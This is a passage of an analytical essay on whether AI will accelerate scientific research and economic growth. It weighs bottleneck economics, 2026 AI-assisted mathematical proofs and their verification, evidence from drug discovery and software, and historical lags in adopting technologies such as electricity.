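Fusion has the same problem, though better design may help more here. ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in France, has cost its members more than 20 billion euros. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will start in 2034, and tests with the fuel mixture that a power station would use will start in 2039. AI can't make concrete set much faster. But if it helped engineers design a smaller reactor that worked as well, they could build and test several in the time it takes to build one the size of ITER, and each would cost less. Particle physicists don't have that option,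 because a small collider of the present kind can't reach much higher energies, however well it is designed.

### The average field or the slowest one

Researchers disagree about how these differences affect overall progress. If total progress is an average, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology could deliver a century of progress in a decade even while medicine and particle physics stood still. In the models of Aghion and colleagues, by contrast, the slow but essential parts would hold back the whole.

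Their argument comes from the economist William Baumol, who described the "cost disease" in the 1960s. When some industries become more productive, their wages rise, and other employers have to pay more to keep their staff. Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* gives the example of hairdressers, who earn far more than in 1950 although hairdressing has not become dramatically more productive. The goods from the fast industries also get so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on them. The slow industries therefore come to dominate the economy, as health care and education have done while farming shrank. Jones says in his talk that Americans spend much more on restaurant meals than on computers, although a restaurant works much as it did 50 years ago.

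The 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast and construction stays the same, the economy may only double in size, because an article is a poor substitute for a house. Taking the harmonic mean of the two speedups gives almost exactly that result if nobody changes jobs. If writers can retrain as builders, the economy becomes 3.3 times as large.

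At any one moment, MacAskill and Moorhouse have the arithmetic on their side. Total productivity growth is then roughly an average of growth in each industry, weighted by spending. Baumol's effect changes the weights. Suppose half of spending goes to fast industries, whose productivity grows 20 per cent a year, and half to industries that don't improve at all. The table compares fixed weights with weights that shift as they would if θ between the two halves were −1:

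| After | Productivity, fixed weights | Productivity, shifting weights | Fast half's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 29 per cent |
| 20 years | 6.2-fold | 3.0-fold | 14 per cent |
| 30 years | 15-fold | 3.5-fold | 6 per cent |

The two views differ only modestly in the first decade, but fourfold by the third. A century of ordinary progress, at 1.25 per cent a year, multiplies productivity by about 3.5. To match that in ten years, the fast half would have to improve 12-fold with fixed weights and about 180-fold with shifting weights. In the shifting case, no improvement would be enough if industries that stand still made up more than 54 per cent of spending at the start. The outcome depends on how much of the economy AI leaves untouched, and on a θ for the whole economy that nobody has reliably estimated, since Ahmadpoor and Jones's estimate of −1 applies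 to research.

The historical record is also consistent with either strong or mild bottlenecks. Jones notes that a dollar buys about 10^17 times as much computing as it did 50 years ago, while the productivity of the whole economy has roughly tripled. Strong bottlenecks would explain the gap, but so would the milder bottlenecks of a geometric mean if computing had a weight of only 3 per cent. Something outside research may also be holding growth back. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found that firms get as many ideas for their research money as before and still turn them into growth, but that something common to all firms lowers growth.

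Aghion and his co-authors are less pessimistic than their argument may sound. In one version of their model, AI and other machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy then grows steadily without ever being fully automated, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income because the few tasks they still do are so valuable. Jones also thinks modest accelerations matter. If productivity grew 2.6 per cent a year instead of 1.8, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's rather than 15 times.

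Productivity is also a poor measure of some kinds of progress. A new weapon or a new way of editing embryos matters to a government even if restaurants, building sites and nursing homes haven't changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse's average may therefore understate progress in the fast fields.

### Simulation, better experiments and robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to find ways around slow experiments too. They model research effort as a geometric mean of thinking and of equipment and physical work, giving thinking a weight of 0.7 because wages make up about 70 per cent of research spending. If thinking becomes a thousand times as plentiful and nothing else changes, research effort rises 126-fold. With a harmonic mean and the same weights, it rises only 3.3-fold. Much of the disagreement about AI and science is about whether a great deal of thinking can substitute for a missing experiment,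 and so about which mean is closer to the truth.

Simulation can sometimes replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it could replace many of them in materials science, robotics and parts of biology, and AlphaFold is the strongest evidence for this. Jones also cites AlphaFold, but points out that a drug developer who knows a protein's shape still faces many experimental steps. Simulated clinical trials are a much more distant prospect, because nobody has data on how whole human bodies respond to untried drugs that compares with the laboratory data behind AlphaFold.

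Better-designed experiments may help more widely. Suppose researchers have 1,024 possible explanations and each test takes a month. Testing them one by one would take more than 40 years on average, while tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations would find the right one in ten months. Tests this efficient are rare, but when an experiment is expensive and AI reasoning costs little, it makes sense to use a great deal of reasoning to choose the experiment. In medicine, AI that picked better candidates could raise the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to one in three. The same clinics would then produce more than three times as many new drugs, although each drug would take as long as before.

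Robots would ease the shortage of workers. A machine that runs around the clock works about four times as many hours as a technician, and a company can buy a thousand such machines. The Gradient's essay doubts that growth can speed up greatly without much better robots, and adds that a lot of practical skill has never been written down, so AI can't learn it from text. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people could carry out experiments under AI direction until robots are ready. Neither people nor robots can make the cells grow faster, though biologists may find a quicker test that answers the same question. A reader commenting in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that it is hard to be confident that there is no way around a given bottleneck. That is true, but it is equally hard to be confident that AI will find a way around it within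 a decade.

Better measurements could narrow the disagreement. Jones proposes breaking a research project into tasks, comparing what AI and people achieve on each at the same cost, and varying the effort spent on single tasks to see how the final result changes. PaperBench, a test based on 20 machine-learning papers, already divides the work of replicating them into 8,316 separately graded tasks. It covers only replication, and only in a field that doesn't need laboratory work, so biology and engineering would need their own tests.

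Research budgets would also be informative. If AI does half of a field's tasks and θ is −1, the share of spending on those tasks should fall to about 9 per cent once AI work is 100 times as cheap as human work. If the tasks combine as a geometric mean instead, the share should stay at 50 per cent. The comparison is only fair while the list of automated tasks stays the same, and that list is still growing.

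In medicine, the most informative measures will be the success rate in phase 2 and 3 trials and the time from the first human dose to approval. If AI-designed drugs do much better on both, thought can replace much slow experimentation. A surge of new candidates entering phase 1 could happen whether or not that is true.

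## What has been measured in science and engineering so far

If slow experiments hold research back, general AI should so far have helped mathematics most and experimental biology least. The evidence from 2026 fits this, though its quality varies widely. Mathematicians can name theorems that an AI system proved. In medicine, the best evidence comes from specialised systems. For software and for science as a whole, researchers mostly have counts of code changes, papers and hours saved.

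### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, where ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν is its viscosity, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included a question about these equations among its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time. Real water can't reach infinite speed, so such a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

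Mathematicians can't rule out a blowup just by tracking the fluid's total energy. If a whirl shrinks to half its size in every direction and doubles its speed, it has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so its total energy halves. In principle, a flow could keep shrinking and speeding up like this without running out of energy.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) describes a proof that a fluid at rest can blow up when a smooth force acts on it. The official problem accepts this as an answer. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that two of the four routes to the prize involve a breakdown, and both allow an outside force.

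A force f that produces a blowup is easy to find, because a mathematician can write down any flow of constant density and set f to whatever is left after working out the other terms. But if the velocity becomes infinite, the force normally does too, which the rules don't permit. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner, longer and faster. Its acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

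OpenAI produced the proof with an unreleased model that it considers significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. About 10,000 copies worked at once as agents, exchanging 2.7 million messages, and reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff helped by giving groups of agents different versions of the problem and using the programming tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. They also gave the agents a solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 other agents had found in about 50 hours.

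The AI system was much faster than people, but not obviously cheaper. OpenAI's researchers put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. If it was $3 million, the same money would have paid a mathematician $150,000 a year for 20 years.

It's also unclear how long people would have taken to find the proof without AI. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had used AI to solve a related problem. So the proof may have come months or a few years early rather than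 decades.

Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work. It originally said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but that this was unlikely. According to Hindustan Times, the company also says an internal investigation found that Buckmaster's prompts couldn't have influenced the system.

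### What a computer check establishes

OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A mathematician can therefore trust a Lean proof without following it, provided the theorem stated in the file is the intended one. Translating and checking the Navier–Stokes proof took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours.

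Mathematicians who spoke to NPR in September believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from the 166-page paper. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the computer check supports the theorem but not the written argument, which mathematicians had been trying to understand.

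The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". It considers a solution for the prize only once the solution has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money. The version without an outside force was still open then. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup in that case too. They haven't released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else can fully check the result.

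### More than 700 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, largely the work of the same model, on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* counts 719 manuscripts, probably because it excludes those three, and reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

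Three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (0.4 per cent) have been withdrawn, but the share with serious errors may be much higher, because nobody could have checked them all in so short a time. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the others to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished articles.

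The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service. This figure may leave out the time spent on failures, which OpenAI puts in the thousands but hasn't published. With 2,000 failures, the model would have solved about one problem in six. With 9,000, it would have solved one in 25. If each failure took as long as a success, the total would be 19 hours per solved problem with 2,000 failures and 76 with 9,000. Both are still far less than the months or years a mathematician can spend on one problem. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures, which would also show what kinds of problem the model can't solve.

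The choice of problems also matters for judging the release. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suspected the model had generated them itself. A model that generates its own questions can concentrate on those it can answer. But many of the problems clearly mattered to people. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, found that the release included solutions to many of the problems he was working on.

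### Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn through every direction, from three dimensions to any number. Another disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both so experts could start working out the consequences.

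The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces. The Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists as a mathematically consistent object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have done only the first. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five outside physicists, who kept it private at first. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but they didn't claim to fully understand the written proof.

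In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the result a very important milestone. He doubts that it will change how physicists work, since they already trust the theory's predictions, and he thinks a proof of the mass gap is probably far off. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. AI thus seems to have contributed a great deal of difficult labour to a programme that people had designed and then left unfinished.

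Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, is much more critical. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), written after the committee released the material, he rejects the claim that it solves half of the Millennium problem and sees few of the new ideas he thinks the subject needs. He mainly questions whether the theorem is the one that matters, which a computer can't decide.

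On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis implies that this estimate is never far off. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, for example, and the error would be at most about 2.2 × 10¹², or one part in eight billion. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, so a proof establishes all of them at once.

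Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he said he hadn't yet mastered. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people rebuilt the proof from the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the library's statement, and several checkers by different programmers accepted every step. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

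Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

These were the main results at the end of November 2026:

| Result | Check in Lean | Standing among mathematicians |
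|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Complete | They believe it, but code and paper differ |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Incomplete | They can't fully check it without the missing data |
| The 372 problems of October | About 42 per cent of main results | Most remain unreviewed; three manuscripts withdrawn |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Complete | Five physicists accept it; Woit disputes its importance |
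| Riemann hypothesis | Complete, with several independent checkers | Lean experts certify it; nobody has read all of it |

This is strong evidence that general models have made it much faster to solve precisely stated mathematical problems. The companies chose the problems and paid for the work, but outsiders can run the checkers. Theoretical physics may be next, since much of it is calculation. David Tong of Cambridge told Mint that physicists now obviously turn to a language model for calculations, and that this wasn't true three months earlier.

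### Proteins, an enzyme and new drugs

An older success in biology came from a specialised system, AlphaFold. By 2022 Google DeepMind had published AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had worked out fewer than 200,000 structures in half a century. Google DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, in which scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. If that is right, the predictions led to more laboratory work instead of replacing it, perhaps because a good first guess makes an experiment easier to interpret.

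Scientists who adopt a new tool early may already be more productive than others, so comparing users with non-users can overstate the tool's effect. Google DeepMind also has a stake in the result.

The best-known biological claim for a general model is in dispute. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. How much Claude sped up the discovery depends on how much of the answer was already in those findings and how soon the group would have finished alone. The same difficulty arises with the Navier–Stokes proof, although a computer could check that result, while confirming an enzyme's function takes laboratory work.

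Jayatunga and colleagues examined AI-discovered drug molecules that had completed trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1 trials, which test safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, clearly better than the usual rate. In phase 2 trials, which test benefit, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal, but with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. So AI may already be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but these figures don't show that it picks better ways to treat disease.

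Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design the molecule. The company says it went from starting the target search to the first human trial in under 30 months, about half the typical time. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, which the company reported in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. But these two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the uncertainty ranges for their averages overlapped.

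Another drug, zasocitinib, has gone further. In December 2025, Takeda reported that the drug had succeeded in phase 3 trials against psoriasis. Its designers relied heavily on simulating the physics of molecules, along with machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug.

None of this measures what general models can do for medicine, because work on all these drugs began years before the current models existed. Even if a model from 2026 cut discovery and preclinical work to one year, trials on the typical timetable would not produce good evidence of whether the drug worked until around 2031. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Hall finds no acceleration in drug discovery or experimental biology comparable to that in mathematics. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that laboratory automation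 is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

### More code than finished software

Software is the easiest part of engineering to measure, because programmers keep a record of every change they make. He et al. found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, about doubled with AI. The amount of useful software may not have doubled, though, because a pull request can be anything from a major feature to a corrected spelling mistake, and a reviewer can reject it.

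Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but raised releases, the versions of software that developers publish, by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise to match.

A bottleneck could produce a gap of this size. If coding was originally about 36 per cent of the work and now goes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, releases come 1.3 times as fast. Deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with users could easily account for the other 64 per cent. Alternatively, developers may be splitting the same work into more changes, writing code they later discard, or building large programs they haven't released yet. Releases are a better measure than code, but they don't show whether the software improved. Downloads depend on marketing and on how many programs people want.

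Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to be careful with surveys. METR later found it harder to run such trials because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

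### Scientists in many fields

The broadest recent evidence comes from *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It combines about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. It matches all three to one list of scientific tasks so that they can be compared.

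Scientists made up a larger share of Gemini use than of employment, and nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day. They mostly used general models for analysis, programming and writing, and specialised models for predictions and data in their own field. This makes it harder to tell what sped up a project, since a biologist might use AlphaFold to predict a structure and Gemini to write the program that analyses it.

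The scientists reported saving just under seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. If a 40-hour week's work now takes 33 hours, and the freed time is equally productive, output rises by about a fifth. Checking may use up some of the saving. Codreanu told Hall that 46 per cent of scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking what the AI produced. If checking took exactly a quarter, the gain would be about 15 per cent. Either gain would be a big improvement for a tool that cost a laboratory little, but far less than the tenfold acceleration that Jones calls transformative.

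All of these figures depend on scientists' own estimates, and METR's experiment gives reason to doubt such estimates. The scientists were recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Staff at Google, which sells AI to scientists, led the study. The Gemini records aren't self-reported, but they show only how people use AI, not whether their research goes faster.

The answers about bottlenecks are less likely to be biased in AI's favour. About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years, and 41 per cent reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and, with AI, now produces thirteen instead of ten. After a year it has 36 untested hypotheses and no more results than before. It gains only if it can identify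 the ten most promising hypotheses each month.

In a study published in Nature in January 2026, Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists over one another's work.

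Both results can be true, because a scientist gains by moving to a topic with plenty of data, where AI works well, even if many others have moved there too. Hao and colleagues' comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the difference in output, since the scientists who adopt AI may have larger teams, more money or more ambition. Their data also go back decades, so much of the AI in them is specialised machine learning rather than the general systems of 2026. Still, almost half of the scientists in the Google survey said that AI pushed them towards safer, more incremental projects, and only 28 per cent thought it helped them do more speculative work, according to Mint.

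### More output and more progress

Output such as papers, proofs and code changes adds to progress only if someone can use it. Progress here means a rise in A, the term in the idea production function for what people know or can do. A field could triple its papers and make little more progress if the extra ones were minor, wrong or impossible to follow, or if reviewers had no time to find the good ones.

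A proof can be useful even if nobody ever understands it. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, secures every theorem that assumed the hypothesis. More often, though, mathematicians want a proof for its methods, which they can apply to other problems. *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026) reports that Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasted two results from the summer of 2026. In July, Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, after a weekend's work with AI. Mathematicians quickly understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later, AI made huge progress on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of 1s and −1s with special properties, but without showing how it had done so.

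The loss could eventually affect people outside mathematics. *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician's article in Nautilus, gives the example of compressed sensing, a method from the 2000s that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements, so patients don't have to lie still for as long. Its inventors had to combine several areas of mathematics and ask a question nobody had set them, which the mathematician thinks current AI couldn't have done alone. That is one mathematician's judgement, and AI abilities in mathematics have changed quickly. But none of the large results of 2026 settles the matter, because nearly all of them answer questions people had already asked.

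A better test of progress is whether other researchers build on a result. By early autumn, they had built on OpenAI's mathematics in only one or two cases, according to Mint, though that was soon after the release. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had let him avoid several technical difficulties in his own research. But nobody had verified the proof by late November, according to 72news.ru (2026), citing the Financial Times, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it. If the proof is wrong, he will still have to deal with those difficulties.

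## From discovery to everyday use

Most discoveries need a good deal of further work before anyone outside the laboratory notices them, although a mathematician can use a new theorem on the day it appears. If a research team trains an AI system to spot early pancreatic cancer on ordinary scans, a company still has to turn it into a product that works with each hospital's scanners and records, and sell it at a price that hospitals or insurers will pay. A regulator has to approve it. Hospitals then have to buy computers, train staff and reorganise their work. If the system sends twice as many patients for follow-up tests and the hospital adds no appointments, patients will wait longer.

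### Delay and pace

Faster research shortens only the first part of this process. If research takes 5 years and the later steps take 15, making research ten times faster cuts the total from 20 years to 15.5. But a delay doesn't reduce the number of inventions that eventually arrive. If every invention took exactly 15 years to reach ordinary use, and researchers made a century of progress in a decade, society would also get that progress within a decade, starting 15 years later.

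Varying delays between discovery and everyday use spread the changes out. Suppose the delays range evenly from 5 to 45 years. The century of progress would then arrive over 50 years, with at most two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in any single year. If the delays ranged only from 1 to 6 years, some years would bring ten years' worth. So the effect on society depends on both how fast research goes and whether AI shortens the long delays.

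### Adoption lags and electric factories

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster. The average lag was more than a century for steamships but about a decade for the internet.

The 45-year average may overstate the delay for rich countries, because it includes many poor ones. But it covers only the time until a country starts using a technology, and ordinary use can take much longer. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling behind in how much they used them. Something similar may be happening among companies. EIG cites research by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates suggesting that ideas now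 spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest.

The electrification of American factories is the best-known case of slow adoption. Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and only slightly more than half in the early 1920s.

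At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then rearrange the floor, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the others. Architects and engineers had to learn to design such factories. David found that the growth in electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

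Factory owners also had a good financial reason to delay switching from steam to electricity. Suppose a new power system of either kind costs $100,000, interest is 8 per cent, and running costs are $27,000 a year for steam and $20,000 for electricity. Someone building a factory would choose electricity, which costs $28,000 a year including interest, over steam, which costs $35,000. But an owner with a working steam system pays only its running costs of $27,000, and so saves money by keeping it until it wears out. A better technology can therefore take decades to spread even if everyone understands its advantages.

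### The case for "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to follow a similar path. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is "normal" in the sense that people and institutions will shape its effects and it will take decades to transform the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean minor.

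*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them, and the changes in organisations, laws and habits that make them most useful. The slides illustrate these stages with programming. Researchers develop language models, companies build AI code editors on top of them, and individuals start making simple apps. Extremely personalised software might come much later.

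Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. A model that gets 90 per cent of invoices right may do well on a benchmark, but if a company can't tell which tenth it got wrong, someone still has to check them all. Developers often need to see a product in real use to make it reliable, but customers want it to be reliable before they depend on it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this exchange between research and use as a major difference from scenarios in which a company develops superintelligence largely in its own lab.

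The strongest part of the argument, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) present it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that AI can't remove limits outside the system by improving its own design. For instance, a cleverer model doesn't automatically gain access to a hospital's records or the legal right to prescribe drugs. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think society has many chances to influence the outcome and can worry less about how quickly capabilities improve.

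Narayanan and Kapoor consider their central claim so weak that many readers find it almost a tautology. It is hard to deny that AI must be in use before it can affect the economy, and that the slowest necessary stage limits the pace. But it doesn't follow that that stage must take decades. That prediction depends on whether AI shares the features that made electrification slow.

### Reasons AI might spread faster

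AI can reach users faster than electricity did. Factories and homes needed wires first, but most people already own a phone or computer that can access a chatbot, and a company can give all its users a better model overnight. AI still needs new data centres and power stations, though users don't have to build them. This advantage is largest for work done on computers and much smaller for robots or new materials, which someone has to manufacture.

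The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, disputes the claims that AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on its speed. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the idea that safety concerns could delay the use of advanced AI for decades.

AI may also help workplaces reorganise. In 1900 few engineers knew how to lay out an electric factory, and each new expert had to learn the skill separately. Copies of an AI system that had reorganised one insurance office could help thousands of others, though the first insurer might not want its competitors to benefit.

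In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not also manage other AI systems. If a model lacks a skill, its developer can pay people to record themselves doing the work and add the recordings to the next round of training. New companies could also build their operations around AI from the start, much as someone building a new factory could choose electric motors.

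Much of the delay between a discovery and its everyday use comes from people a company doesn't control. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political opposition, and says people too readily assume competition will remove these obstacles. Preparing a legal filing in minutes with AI doesn't make the court hear the case sooner.

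Slow adoption offers the least protection against harms that need only a few users. If one in a million of 800 million users wanted to attack a power grid, those 800 people wouldn't have to wait for hospitals and insurers to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can still be right that risks arise when someone deploys AI, but one deployment may be enough to cause the harm. Their argument about pace therefore applies better to productivity and employment than to deliberate attacks.

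### Narayanan's position in 2026

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026, Narayanan was more cautious. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity made future effects very different from past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

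Arvind Narayanan still didn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But he expected future jobs to be radically different, and acknowledged that AI researchers and programmers were having to adapt before most other people. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he predicted that AI's main effects would take "decades, not months or years" because so many things have to go right before a capable model usefully changes the economy.

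The comparison with electricity is a good one if AI remains a tool that people fit into existing work, but much weaker if AI can do the fitting itself. Electrification was slow partly because too few people understood the new technology.

### Wide access and shallow use

ChatGPT spread much faster than electricity did. OpenAI released it in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. Lee Vinsel nonetheless told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

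A weekly user may ask one question about a recipe, so the number of users is a poor measure of economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay made this point with figures from 2024: 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, repeats these figures, though use at work has grown since 2024.

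Only about 17 per cent of American firms were using AI in March 2026, according to the Census Bureau survey that Baily and colleagues cite. Some firms already used AI before ChatGPT appeared, so the share has risen by at most about 5 percentage points a year since then. That may still be faster than the spread of electric motors, whose share of factory power rose by 2 or 3 points a year between 1900 and the early 1920s. But a firm can count as an AI user while doing nearly all of its work as before, whereas each extra point for electric motors meant factories had replaced machinery.

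Use also varies widely by industry. In May 2026, according to Baily and colleagues, 31 per cent of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7 per cent across all sectors. In their case studies, companies in health care, finance and electricity were experimenting with AI too, but regulation, skill shortages and costs often hindered them.

Large companies appear to use AI far more than small ones, but using it doesn't always add to profit. In McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, only 37 per cent said AI contributed to operating profit. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*, which cites the survey, attributes the low share to firms adding AI tools without changing their systems or the way they work.

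That is plausible, and David's history would lead one to expect it. But profit is an imperfect measure of productivity. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, competition may turn the savings into lower premiums rather than higher profits. Companies also pay for training and new software before they see the gains. So neither the 37 per cent figure nor the wide use of AI shows whether it is raising productivity.

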